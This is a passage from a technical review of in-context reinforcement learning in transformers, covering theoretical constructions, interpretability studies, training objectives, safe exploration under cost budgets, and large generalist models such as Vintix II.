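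The weights are much stronger evidence than a performance score because they show which calculation the network performs. The theory of why training produces these weights is less complete. Wang and colleagues identify a set of weights that the average training update never moves the network out of, but they prove this only for a single layer and don't prove that training reaches the set.

A sequel, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025), proves that the TD weights are a global minimizer of a pretraining loss. That loss is the size of the average training update, so any weights at which the average update is zero minimize it. A linear-attention network with all weights at zero also meets this condition, even though it assigns every state a value of 0, because a small change to any one weight has no effect on its output. The result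 shows that training can stay at the TD weights, but not why it tends to reach them rather than other minimizers.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extend the construction to the softmax attention of ordinary transformers. Each layer changes a state's value by a weighted average of all the TD errors in the context, with more weight on states with similar features. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of layers and the length of the context grow, provided most of each state's attention falls on its own visits. For $\gamma=0.9$, that share must be above 95 percent, and the guaranteed error then shrinks by less than 5 percent per layer, so a tenfold reduction takes at least 45 layers. They also trained three-layer networks with some weights fixed at zero. During training, attention became concentrated in this way, and the signs of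 the TD formula appeared in the weights only after attention was partly concentrated.

### Updates that improve a policy

All of these TD networks estimate values for a policy that someone else has chosen. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, add the choice of actions. Their main example is SARSA, which applies the TD idea to the value of taking an action $a$ in a state $s$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. After $n$ steps, the coefficients change to

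$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[r_{i+1}+\gamma\langle w,\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})\rangle-\langle w,\phi(s_i,a_i)\rangle\big]\phi(s_i,a_i).$$

Liang and Lai prove that a single block of linear attention can compute this update exactly. The block's input contains the recent steps and the current coefficients $w$, and its output is the new $w$. Ordinary software then uses the new $w$ to choose actions, records more experience and calls the block again.

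They prove the same for actor-critic, which keeps a value estimate (the critic) and a separate set of coefficients $\lambda$ for the policy (the actor). The critic learns by TD, and its errors $\delta_i$ also train the actor:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,\delta_i\,g_\lambda(s_i,a_i).$$

The vector $g_\lambda$ points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, so an action followed by a positive error becomes more likely. The block receives $g_\lambda$ already computed. When Liang and Lai supplied the raw policy features instead, the trained network no longer recovered the exact actor update.

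They trained both networks on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. For SARSA, the loss was the squared distance between the network's output and the correct update:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big\lVert \mathrm{TF}_\theta(H)-w_{\text{SARSA}}\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H)$ is the network's output for the input $H$. The learned weights matched the construction almost perfectly, up to scale. On 100 new tasks, the networks updated their own coefficients repeatedly, and the resulting returns stayed close to those of the exact formulas and approached the best possible. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path around a cliff, in a type of task absent from its training.

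Liang and Lai prove that, for linear attention trained in infinitely small steps, the loss falls exponentially and the weights converge to a correct setting if they start close enough to one and the training tasks are varied enough. The theorem does not cover starts far from the solution, but in the experiments, training succeeded from small random values in the blocks that mattered, with the other blocks set to zero. Two ReLU heads matched the exact updates, while softmax attention and a single ReLU head did not. This fits the LinUCB construction, which needs separate heads for positive and negative errors.

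The choice of target matters more for algorithm distillation. Liang and Lai's network receives the correct new coefficients after every update, so it only has to learn a formula from its inputs and outputs. A transformer trained on learning histories is given the source's actions and would have to infer from them that the source has coefficients and how they change. Liang and Lai's network also receives its current coefficients at every call, so experience older than the latest 20 steps can affect it only through $w$. Their results show that attention can perform policy improvement and that gradient descent can find the necessary weights when the correct coefficients are given as targets, but not that training to predict actions leads to the same weights.

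Wang and colleagues consider it less surprising for an imitation-trained network to implement the algorithm it imitates, since it is trained to do exactly that. But the loss in algorithm distillation constrains only the actions, so a network could minimize it without computing anything that corresponds to the source algorithm's updates.

### Looking inside a trained network

Laskin and colleagues looked directly inside their distilled transformer only through the attention maps mentioned earlier, which are weak evidence about the algorithm it carries out. A large attention weight shows that information could flow from an earlier step, but not what the network extracts from that step or whether the next action depends on it.

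In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer DPT to navigate 5-by-5 grids and tree-shaped mazes. The context contained an exploratory walk followed by the query state. Each state appeared as a list of ten random numbers that changed from task to task, so the model couldn't recognize a place from training and had to work out from the context which states were neighbors.

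In new grids, the model often went directly to the goal after a single reward in its context. It took shortcuts in over 60 percent of test runs, sometimes through states the recorded walk had never visited. Q-learning, a standard method that updates action values after each move, did worse on the same data.

Fang and Rajan used three techniques to find out how the model did this. They trained linear decoders, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity, such as the distance to the goal, from the network's internal activity. They used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They also blocked attention to chosen parts of the context and measured how much the prediction worsened. Blocking attention is the most informative about cause and effect, because a decoder can recover information that the network doesn't use.

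They first looked for signs of model-free learning, in which an agent such as a Q-learner acts on stored values without predicting where its actions lead. The decoders could recover state values in the grid. However, they worked better for values based on straight-line distance than for values based on the number of moves the agent would need, which suggests they were picking up the layout of the grid. In the tree mazes, the decoders could read values only within two or three steps of the reward. The model acted correctly from much farther away, so it can't have relied on those values alone.

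A model-based agent instead uses knowledge of how states connect to plan a route. If the network did this when it received the query, it would need the states between its position and the goal. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the parts of the context near the query state and near the goal, but low or zero scores to those in between. Blocking the query's attention to the intermediate states also did not prevent correct decisions.

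Fang and Rajan conclude that the network does much of its computation before it reaches the query and stores the results in the tokens that record past moves. In the grid, the early layers appear to join neighboring moves into a map. By the second layer, the decoders could recover both the agent's position and the direction of the goal, even from the tokens of past moves. Blocking attention to tokens near the query state or the goal made the prediction worse when done in the second layer, but not in the first or third. The network seems to compare the query state with the goal's position in the second layer and then choose a move toward the goal.

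The network learned a different method in the tree mazes. In 121 of the test maze's 127 states, the best action is to go back toward the root or, at the goal, to stay. The other six are the junctions on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent must turn left or right. The network marks the recorded moves that lie on this path. The decoders recovered the marks first for moves close to the reward or very far from it, and only in later layers for those in between. In the last layer, the network needs only the tokens that involve the query state. If they carry the mark, they contain enough information to choose the turn. Otherwise, the network predicts the move back toward the root. When the researchers restricted attention to tokens off the path, predictions at the six junctions got worse.

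The evidence against route planning at the moment of decision is good because it comes from interventions as well as decoding. Whether the strategy counts as model-based learning depends on the definition. Joining recorded moves backward from the reward is a form of planning, even if the network does it in advance and only looks up the result later. The detailed accounts of the two strategies are less certain than the negative findings, since Fang and Rajan offer these accounts as hypotheses based mainly on the best of five trained models. Because the contexts came from a fixed exploration policy, the study doesn't show how a network would explore or learn from its own attempts.

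The grid strategy nevertheless resembles the LessWrong critic's simple rule for Dark Room, but Fang and Rajan's model must first build a map from unfamiliar observations. Its skill lies largely in this step. After that, it only has to compare two positions to choose the next move.

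## How the training histories and the training objective change the result

Algorithm distillation needs complete training runs on a thousand or more tasks, and a DPT needs the best action for every training task. Both are hard to obtain outside simple simulations, so several groups have looked for a better training target or for data that is easier to collect. Because they mostly changed one thing at a time, their experiments also show which features of the data and the objective matter.

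### Learning curves made from noise

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the improvement in a learning history has to come from a real learner. For each task, the researchers took a finished policy and recorded an agent that takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise follows the policy. The probability starts at 1, falls slightly after every action, and is zero for the last tenth of the data. The resulting log runs from random play to skilled play, although no agent learned while producing it. The researchers then trained a transformer on such logs in the same way as in algorithm distillation.

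In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the policy was a program with access to the goal's location, yet the transformer learned to find goals that were absent from its training data. The program's moves reveal the task, so training on them can lead a model to treat its own moves as evidence of where the goal is. Heavy noise weakens that evidence. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the program makes its intended move with probability 0.28 and each other move with probability 0.18, so a single move favors one goal over another by at most 1.6 to one, whereas a single reward identifies the goal's location. Noise distillation may work less well in tasks with unreliable rewards, since Vuorio and colleagues found that imitation suffers when rewards are noisier than the expert.

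The method also works with mediocre policies. Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering the noise early, so the best play in the logs reached only 40 percent of the optimal return in Dark Room and 50 percent in Key-to-Door and Watermaze. The transformer earned much higher returns than the best play in the logs: 14.08 against 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door, and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze.

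If half of all actions in the logs are chosen at random from the five possible moves, the intended move still has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1. A model that copied these probabilities exactly would reproduce the noise, but one that favors the most probable move more strongly than the logs do will remove much of it.

The speed of the artificial improvement also mattered. With the total amount of data held constant, Key-to-Door results were best when the noise declined over 2,000 episodes per goal, and worse with schedules of 200, 4,000 or 10,000 episodes. Zisman and colleagues suggest that a fast schedule leaves too little exploration in the data, while a slow one makes the improvement too gradual to detect within a limited context window. Yet even over 2,000 episodes, the noise falls by only about 0.05 percentage points per episode, which is almost undetectable in a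 window of a few episodes. The transformer also overtook the noisy policy within a test of 1,000 episodes. It therefore seems to have learned mainly how to locate the goal from rewards, and much less how to continue a trend of improvement.

Very poor data limited what the transformer could learn. When the best policy in the Key-to-Door logs earned 30 percent of the maximum return, the transformer still outperformed that policy but had trouble finding the door. At 15 percent, agents in the logs hardly ever reached the door, and the transformer learned only to collect the key.

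*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where training on histories generated with noise fails altogether. Its version of Dark Room contains 25 hidden obstacles, and each step onto one incurs a cost of 1. Goals and obstacles are mostly near the center in training rooms and mostly near the edge in test rooms. By the paper's formula, the center has about 17 times the weight of a corner cell in training, and this ratio is reversed at test. A model trained on noisy copies of an optimal policy did not adapt to the test rooms. A model trained on the histories of a real learner did adapt, though more slowly than a network trained directly on reward.

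Moeini and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise, which produces random variations in behavior but no structured exploration. The logs probably also lack examples of learning from collisions. An optimal policy avoids obstacles it has never touched, so a noisy copy of it is no more likely to avoid an obstacle after hitting it than before. An agent can find a single hidden goal by luck and then remember it, but it has to learn 25 obstacles one by one. Since the experiment combined hidden costs with a shift in location, we can't tell which of the two caused the failure.

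### Giving good actions more weight

Many organizations already have records of mediocre decisions, but plain imitation of such records reproduces the mediocrity. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, keep the imitation loss and give better actions more weight. Their Decision Importance Transformer minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i,t}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A(s_t^i,a_t^i)}{\eta}\right)\log P_\theta\big(a_t^i\mid s_t^i,D^i\big),$$

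where $D^i$ is the record of interactions with task $i$. The advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much more return an action brings than the recorded policy's average in that state. The constant $\eta$ controls how strongly the advantage counts.

Suppose a good action leads to a return of 1 and a bad one to 0, and the recorded policy picks the good one 10 percent of the time. Plain imitation also picks it 10 percent of the time. With $\eta = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues used, the weights raise this to 23 percent. With $\eta = 0.2$ they raise it to 94 percent, but errors in the estimated advantages then distort the weights more. An action that never appears in the records gets no weight.

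Estimating the advantages is difficult because the records aren't labeled by task, and each task may have only a few episodes. Dong and colleagues train two more transformers on the whole collection. One predicts the future return from the state, the other from the state and the action, and both use the earlier steps of the same record as context. The difference between their predictions is the estimated advantage.

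In Dark Room, the researchers mixed optimal and random moves to keep the average return below 30 percent of the optimum. The weighted model started below both algorithm distillation and the DPT on new goals, but overtook them within 40 episodes. The same model without the weights did poorly, so the weights account for the improvement. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the weighted model again beat algorithm distillation but stayed behind the DPT, which had the optimal actions as labels.

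The Dark Room records were poor on average, but an optimal policy had supplied some of the moves so that good actions would appear. Dong and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a model could infer nearly optimal actions from random play alone. With their discount factor of 0.8, a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.11 even if the agent walks straight to it, which a random walker rarely does. The advantages are therefore close to zero across most of the room, so all actions get about the same weight and the loss reduces to imitation of random play. A DPT can learn from random contexts only because its labels come from another source.

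### A ready-made lookup reduces the need for data

A transformer trained on learning histories has to learn to look up useful information from earlier in the history. For example, when the agent returns to a cell, the attention layers have to find the record of what happened there before. In language models, attention heads that do this are called induction heads. They find earlier occurrences of the most recent tokens and pass on what followed.

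Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, built n-gram matching into the network. One layer has a fixed attention pattern that gives weight only to places where the preceding $n$ items match the current ones. In grid environments, the items can be positions or whole steps, including action and reward. Camera images almost never match exactly, so a separate network first converts each image into a 4-by-4 table of codes, and two images count as equal if all sixteen codes agree.

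In Key-to-Door, the modified model became nearly optimal after training on 100 goals, while ordinary algorithm distillation leveled off well below that level on the same data. Zisman and colleagues calculate that their model needed up to 27 times fewer recorded steps than Laskin and colleagues used for the original method. Laskin and colleagues may have used more data than necessary, so the comparison on equal data is better evidence.

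The modified model was also less sensitive to the choice of training settings. In Dark Room, with 60 goals and 1,000 histories, it took about 20 random draws of settings such as the learning rate to find a good modified model, and more than 400 to find a good ordinary one. Each run was limited to 10,000 weight updates, which favors a network that starts with a useful operation over one that has to learn it.

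These results suggest that algorithm distillation uses much of its data to learn a general lookup operation that has little to do with reinforcement learning. But the lookup does not remove the need for varied tasks, since neither model could find new goals when trained on only ten.

### Learning values instead of copying actions

All of these methods train the transformer to predict actions. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the transformer and the logs but changed the training target. Their model estimates the value $Q(h,a)$ of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and then takes the action with the highest value. In its simplest form, the loss for one step is

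$$\Big(Q_\theta(h_t,a_t)-\big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q_{\theta'}(h_{t+1},a)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $h_t$ includes the current observation and $\theta'$ is a slowly updated copy of the weights. Reward now appears in the training target as well as in the input.

If a learner made the right move 30 percent of the time, a model trained to predict its actions fits the log best by giving that move a probability of 0.3. A model trained to estimate values compares what followed each move and, if its estimates are accurate, picks the right one every time. It can also combine separate episodes. If one episode leads from the start to a corridor and another leads from the corridor to a reward, the corridor's value carries over to the start, even though no recorded agent went all the way from the start to the reward.

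When a network learns values from fixed logs, the maximum in the formula may select an action that never appears in the logs and whose value the network overestimates. No new experience corrects the error. Tarasov and colleagues therefore compared plain Q-learning (DQN) with two methods designed for fixed data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the logs, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids relying on the values of unrecorded actions.

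The experiments used more than 150 datasets, mostly from versions of Dark Room and Key-to-Door. Each method's score was the area under its curve of returns over successive episodes, divided by the same area for an expert. On new goals in these grid worlds, average scores were higher than algorithm distillation's by 28.8 percent with CQL, 23.7 percent with IQL and 16.6 percent with DQN, although algorithm distillation had received more tuning.

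The size of the value learners' advantage over algorithm distillation depended on the quality of the logs. When the researchers kept only the first third of each learning history, algorithm distillation never scored above 0.4, and all the value learners did much better. When they kept only the last third, where play was nearly optimal, algorithm distillation was competitive as long as the logs covered many goals. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that logs must show improvement from start to finish. Perhaps the last third still contained enough exploration and mistakes to show what to do without a reward.

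The value learners also depended less on the order of the logs. Tarasov and colleagues shuffled the episodes of each history, which removes the progress that algorithm distillation is supposed to copy. The value learners then did better in every case except CQL in a large Dark Room. Sorting the shuffled episodes by return restores a rising curve, but in that room it made DQN and IQL do worse than random order did, and the researchers could not explain why.

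A harder test used XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules. Algorithm distillation scored 0.22, DQN 0.42, CQL 0.40 and IQL 0.46. To save computation, the researchers used one percent of an existing dataset and kept only the first third of each history, so algorithm distillation trained mostly on unskilled early play. In earlier work with the full dataset, it reached a return of about 0.4 when given 500 episodes instead of 150. Much of the gap between algorithm distillation and the other methods in this test therefore reflects the lack of good play in its training data.

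Adding reward to the training objective is not enough to beat imitation. On simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, a value learner with no safeguard against actions missing from the training data did worse than algorithm distillation, which learns by imitation. Two value learners with such a safeguard did better than algorithm distillation.

These comparisons show that action prediction is limited mainly by the source algorithm. A perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, as the analysis by Lin and colleagues implies. If the source was still a beginner when the log ended, training does not push the imitator to become an expert, because better play would make its predictions less accurate. Value learning can produce better play from the same log because it uses rewards to judge the recorded actions. The difference matters much less when logs of competent play are plentiful.

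### Predicting consequences and planning with them

Son and colleagues address a narrower weakness of imitation, the slow learning that a faithful copy inherits from its source. But the logs also record what each action led to, and these facts don't depend on how quickly the source learned from them. Their method, called Distillation for In-Context Planning (DICP), therefore trains the transformer to predict consequences as well as actions:

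$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(r_t,\,o_{t+1},\,R_t\mid o_t,a_t,h_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $R_t$ is the total reward from this step to the end of the episode, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The imitation loss can be the one used in algorithm distillation or the one used in a DPT.

At deployment, the model samples several actions from its usual predictions. For each one, it predicts the reward, the next observation and the remaining return. It then samples further actions based on the predicted observations, which produces a tree of possible futures. A search program keeps only the branches with the highest predicted total return, and the agent takes the first action of the best branch. The process repeats after the real outcome arrives.

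Suppose an agent in Dark Room has reached the goal once, but a faithful copy of the source would still make the right move only 24 percent of the time. Ten sampled proposals would include the right move about 94 percent of the time ($1 - 0.76^{10}$). If the model has learned from its context where the reward was, the search can pick that move immediately instead of waiting for hundreds of simulated updates. But the search can't choose an action the imitating policy never proposes, and its estimates of distant reward still reflect how the source would have acted.

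Son and colleagues tested the method in the dark rooms and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It outperformed versions without planning and needed far fewer interactions than earlier methods on Meta-World. When rewards were frequent and informative, looking one step ahead was often enough.

DICP shows that the limit comes from predicting the source's actions, not from prediction in general. The transformer is still trained only by prediction, yet the agent departs from the source and pursues reward directly. It pursues reward through a search program that the researchers wrote, whereas in plain algorithm distillation any comparable process would have to arise inside the network.

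### Costs, budgets and the violations that remain

An agent that learns by trial and error will make errors, and some of them may be dangerous. In ordinary reinforcement learning, much of the dangerous exploration can take place in training, but a model that learns in context explores after deployment. Moeini and colleagues formalize the problem with a cost $c$ for each step, separate from the reward, and a budget $\delta$ for each episode. The aim is

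$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of the $k$-th episode and $G_c(\tau_k)$ its total cost. The constraint applies from the first episode on, but only to the average, so a single episode may exceed the budget.

The context records the cost of each step alongside the reward, and the model also receives the budget left in the current episode. Moeini and colleagues trained one network, SCARED, directly on reward, with a penalty that grows while episodes exceed the budget. In new rooms, its costs fell and its returns rose as the context filled. It took more risks when given a larger budget, and nearly all its episodes stayed within budget.

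Safe AD, a version of algorithm distillation, learned from the histories of an algorithm that lowers its costs as it trains. It adapted in the grid world, but in continuous navigation its costs did not fall, and with a simulated four-legged robot its costs rose while its returns declined. It also did not respond consistently to the cost limit it was given. The histories came from learners trained under at most three different limits, so they contained little evidence of how behavior should change with the limit.

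In a follow-up to that work, Kwon and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the training data. Their hand-written teacher explores more when more of its budget remains, and it avoids hazards only after incurring a cost from them. Noisy copies of an optimal policy don't show this learning. When they drew the teacher's starting budget at random instead of always using the maximum, Safe AD's final return in the grid world rose by 0.167, its average cost fell by about 0.8, and the share of episodes that exceeded the budget fell by 8.5 percentage points. In the two navigation tasks, the return nearly doubled, but the costs also rose.

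They also added a correction at deployment, called A-Lag. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the agent samples from

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)} .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero for each new task. It rises after an episode that exceeds the cost budget and falls after one that stays below it, while the network's weights don't change. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, setting $\lambda=1$ reduces the probability of the first from 50 to 27 percent.

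| Environment | Episodes over budget, Safe AD | Episodes over budget, A-Lag | Final return, Safe AD | Final return, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 22.9% | 18.0% | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| Navigation, simple robot | 13.9% | 13.7% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Navigation, car | 20.7% | 16.4% | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| Running, two-legged robot | 12.3% | 15.8% | 206.7 | 218.5 |
| Running, four-legged robot | 35.6% | 18.4% | 350.9 | 286.4 |

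A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments, usually with some loss of return, but it still exceeded the budget in 14 to 18 percent of its episodes. Some violations are hard to avoid in the grid world, because 50 of its 169 cells are obstacles and the agent can discover an obstacle only by stepping on it. Even the teacher, which follows explicit rules for staying within its budget, exceeded it in about 5 percent of its grid-world episodes. The stronger version of the teacher exceeded it in up to 13 percent of episodes in the other environments.

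The correction offers no protection in the first episode on a new task, because $\lambda$ starts at zero. In every environment, A-Lag's violations became less frequent and smaller after that episode. The correction also looks only one step ahead, so it can't avoid a low-cost action that leads to a high-cost situation. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed context, raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected predicted cost, but this does not guarantee that the real cost stays within the budget. With the four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time (12 units against 6), so the average overrun per episode was about the same.

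## Longer histories and more varied tasks

Most of the experiments so far used short episodes in a single kind of environment. Longer episodes become a problem because the context has to hold several of them, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. Four episodes of 20 steps, as in Dark Room, come to 80 steps. Four episodes of 1,000 steps come to 4,000, which is 50 times as many, so attention has to compare about 2,500 times as many pairs of positions.

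Merging each step's observation, action and reward into one token makes the sequence a third as long, so attention compares about a ninth as many pairs of tokens. The computation still grows with the square of the history's length unless the model stops comparing every step with every other.

### Summarizing the past instead of storing it

Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. Like the recurrent networks of 2016, it reads the sequence one step at a time and carries a state of fixed size:

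$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B x_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k .$$

Here $x_k$ is the input at step $k$, $h_k$ the state, $y_k$ the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned. Each step takes the same amount of computation regardless of the history's length, so the 4,000-step context takes 50 times as much computation as the 80-step one, instead of 2,500 times as much.

However, the model doesn't keep an exact record of the history. If part of the state keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, an input from 50 steps ago has only half a percent of its original weight. At 99.9 percent, an input from 1,000 steps ago still has 37 percent, but it is mixed with everything that came later. Mamba adjusts its coefficients to each input, so it can learn to retain more from a rewarded step than from an uneventful one, but it can't look up the step itself, as a transformer can.

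Beaussant and Mounsif distilled learning histories from four simulated robot tasks with episodes of 50 to 200 steps. A two-joint arm had to reach a hidden target, a larger arm to push a cylinder to an unknown place, a cheetah-like robot to run at an unknown speed, and a four-legged robot to run in an unknown direction. Mamba achieved higher returns than a transformer of similar size in all four. The margin was small for reaching and running speed, and larger for pushing and running direction, where the transformer barely learned.

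The amount of history the model needed depended on the task. For running speed, Mamba learned well only when its context held the entire thinned-out learning history, which could reach 50,000 steps with the paper's settings. For reaching, a shorter context led to faster learning. Laskin and colleagues' finding that two to four episodes are enough therefore doesn't hold for every task.

Laskin and colleagues had avoided Atari because its episodes last thousands of steps, and the episodes in these experiments are still shorter than that. Beaussant and Mounsif call their environments manageable for a transformer. The test tasks were also close to the training tasks. With 30 training directions drawn at random, a new direction is on average about six degrees from the nearest training direction.

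Ma and colleagues keep the transformer and summarize only the older part of its history. Their method, recurrent algorithm distillation, uses two networks. The first predicts actions from a short window of recent steps and a summary of everything before them. When the window fills, the second compresses it and the previous summary into a few vectors called latent tokens, which don't correspond to particular steps. In Dark Room, the window holds 25 steps (75 tokens) and the summary has 15 tokens. The five latest steps stay in the window after each compression, so the second network updates the summary every 20 steps, which is the length of one episode.

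A learned gate decides how much of the old summary $z$ to replace:

$$z \leftarrow (1-g)\odot z + g\odot(c+\delta),$$

where $c$ is the newly compressed summary, $\delta$ a learned correction, and $g$ a number between 0 and 1 for each component. With $g=0.1$, about 35 percent of a component's value survives ten compressions. The compressor first learns to produce summaries from which another network can reconstruct the original steps. Then the whole system trains on predicting the source algorithm's actions, which favors keeping whatever helps with that prediction and dropping the rest.

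A bandit task with an interruption shows that the summary can preserve results from outside the context window. The model makes 50 pulls, random actions without reward follow, and then the model makes 50 more pulls on the same arms. With a 50-step window, ordinary algorithm distillation lost its earlier results during a 50-step interruption and had to explore again. The recurrent version kept them with a window of the same length. It also matched UCB, the source algorithm, when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, although the interruptions in training always lasted 50.

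Ordinary distillation with a 300-step window handled the familiar interruption but did much worse with the longer ones. The window was large enough to hold both sets of pulls and a 200-step interruption, so lost information can't be the reason. The model had probably never learned to use evidence from so far back. A larger window therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use everything in it.

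Recurrent distillation needed only 19 percent of the usual computation per action in Dark Room, 42 percent in Key-to-Door, and 7 percent on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, where its context was 300 tokens instead of 1,200. Its returns were higher than ordinary distillation's in both grid worlds and generally at least as high on the robot-arm tasks. A DPT trained with optimal actions as labels still did better than both in Key-to-Door. On the interrupted bandit, the recurrent model took about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, more than either ordinary version, and Ma and colleagues name unstable training as a key limitation.

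Like Mamba, recurrent distillation has so far mainly reduced the computation needed for familiar kinds of task or made performance on them more reliable. Its longest episodes had 100 steps. The largest models in this line of work kept ordinary attention and were designed mainly to cover many tasks at once.

### One model for many tasks

Breadth can mean many tasks in one kind of environment or several kinds of environment. XLand-100B, a dataset by Nikulin and colleagues, has the first kind of breadth, with learning histories from nearly 30,000 tasks in XLand-MiniGrid and about 100 billion steps in total. The tasks differ in their goals and in their rules, such as what happens when two objects meet, so remembering one rewarded place is often not enough. But they all use the same grid, moves, and stock of objects and rules. The tasks remain hard for algorithm distillation, whose returns stayed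 modest even with a full dataset from this family.

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, took the other route and trained a single model of 300 million weights across four domains. It learned 87 tasks: 45 for a robot arm, 15 for a pair of robot hands, 11 for simulated bodies such as walkers and swimmers, and 16 versions of an industrial control problem. The data came to 223 million steps. Running a learner on every task would have been expensive, so the researchers made artificial learning histories in the manner of noise distillation. For continuous actions, they mixed the expert's action with a random action $u$,

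$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,a_{\text{expert}} + \varepsilon\,u ,$$

and lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0 over the course of each history.

The model's context held 8,192 steps at one token per step, about twice the 4,000 steps of the example above. Tasks with the same format of observations and actions shared an input and an output network. The model was given the format but not the identity of the task, and the researchers rescaled observations and rewards to make the task harder to identify from the raw numbers.

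On the training tasks, the model started with an empty context, improved over successive episodes and came close to the experts in all four domains. It also beat two earlier generalist models on the two domains they shared. However, Polubarov and colleagues measured their model after the number of episodes that worked best for each task, which somewhat inflates its results.

The model still came close to the experts on tasks that differed from its training set in small ways, such as gravity altered by 10 percent, a thicker medium around the simulated bodies, or new settings of the industrial problem. It mostly failed on new manipulation tasks. Polubarov and colleagues give examples in which it reached 47 percent of the expert's score at unlocking a door with the robot arm and 31 percent at opening an inward door with the robot hands. It did no better than random actions at picking an object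 from a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. They conclude that the model can't yet deal with significantly new tasks, and suggest that 87 training tasks are too few.

### Vintix II and its unseen tasks

Polubarov and colleagues changed both the training method and the scale for the successor, Vintix II (April 2026). The model has 928 million weights and was trained on 710 million steps of data from 209 tasks in ten domains. It is a DPT, so it predicts the expert's action from a shuffled set of up to 4,096 past steps.

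To avoid averaging over the possible best actions, as the seller in the earlier example did with prices, Vintix II uses flow matching, which turns random noise into an action. Training draws a random starting point $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,a^*$ on the line to the expert's action $a^*$, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(h,x_t,t)-(a^*-x_0)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

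where $h$ is the transformer's summary of the context and $v_\theta$ the predicted direction of travel. To act, the model starts from fresh noise and follows these directions. If the best action could be either $-1$ or $1$, some starting points lead to $-1$ and others to $1$, so the model samples one of the two.

Polubarov and colleagues held out 46 tasks from nine domains. For the tenth, they tested the model on the 11 training tasks with altered physics. On their scale, random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The table gives the medians of their task-by-task scores when the model started with an empty context.

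| Domain | What is new in the unseen tasks | Median, training tasks | Median, unseen tasks | Range, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | Gravity and viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Industrial control | Setpoint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heating and cooling (SinerGym) | Weather | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.2 |
| City energy use (CityLearn) | Month of the year | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
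| Driving (MetaDrive) | Road layout | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Control theory (ControlGym) | Controlled system | 1.0 | 1.0 | −4.5 to 1.0 |
| Humanoid (HumEnv) | Pose or movement to perform | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Physics puzzles (Kinetix) | Machine and obstacles | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | Manipulation task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Two robot hands (Bi-DexHands) | Manipulation task | 1.0 | −0.45 | −1.3 to 0.3 |

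The model nearly always does well when only a parameter changes, such as gravity, the weather or the course of a road. Those scores are weak evidence of in-context learning because a slight change in gravity, for example, may hardly affect the best way to run. A policy that ignored its context might score almost as well. Polubarov and colleagues report that on the training tasks in four domains, including simulated bodies and driving, the model came close to the expert's performance in its first episode. Such early skill comes from the weights, by Run and Ding's definition.

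Changed goals are a better test, because the model can't have learned a new goal during training. The researchers moved the goals in the 45 robot-arm training tasks to new positions, and the model averaged 85 percent of the expert's score. It did badly at new humanoid poses and movements, but it also scored low on many of the humanoid training tasks.

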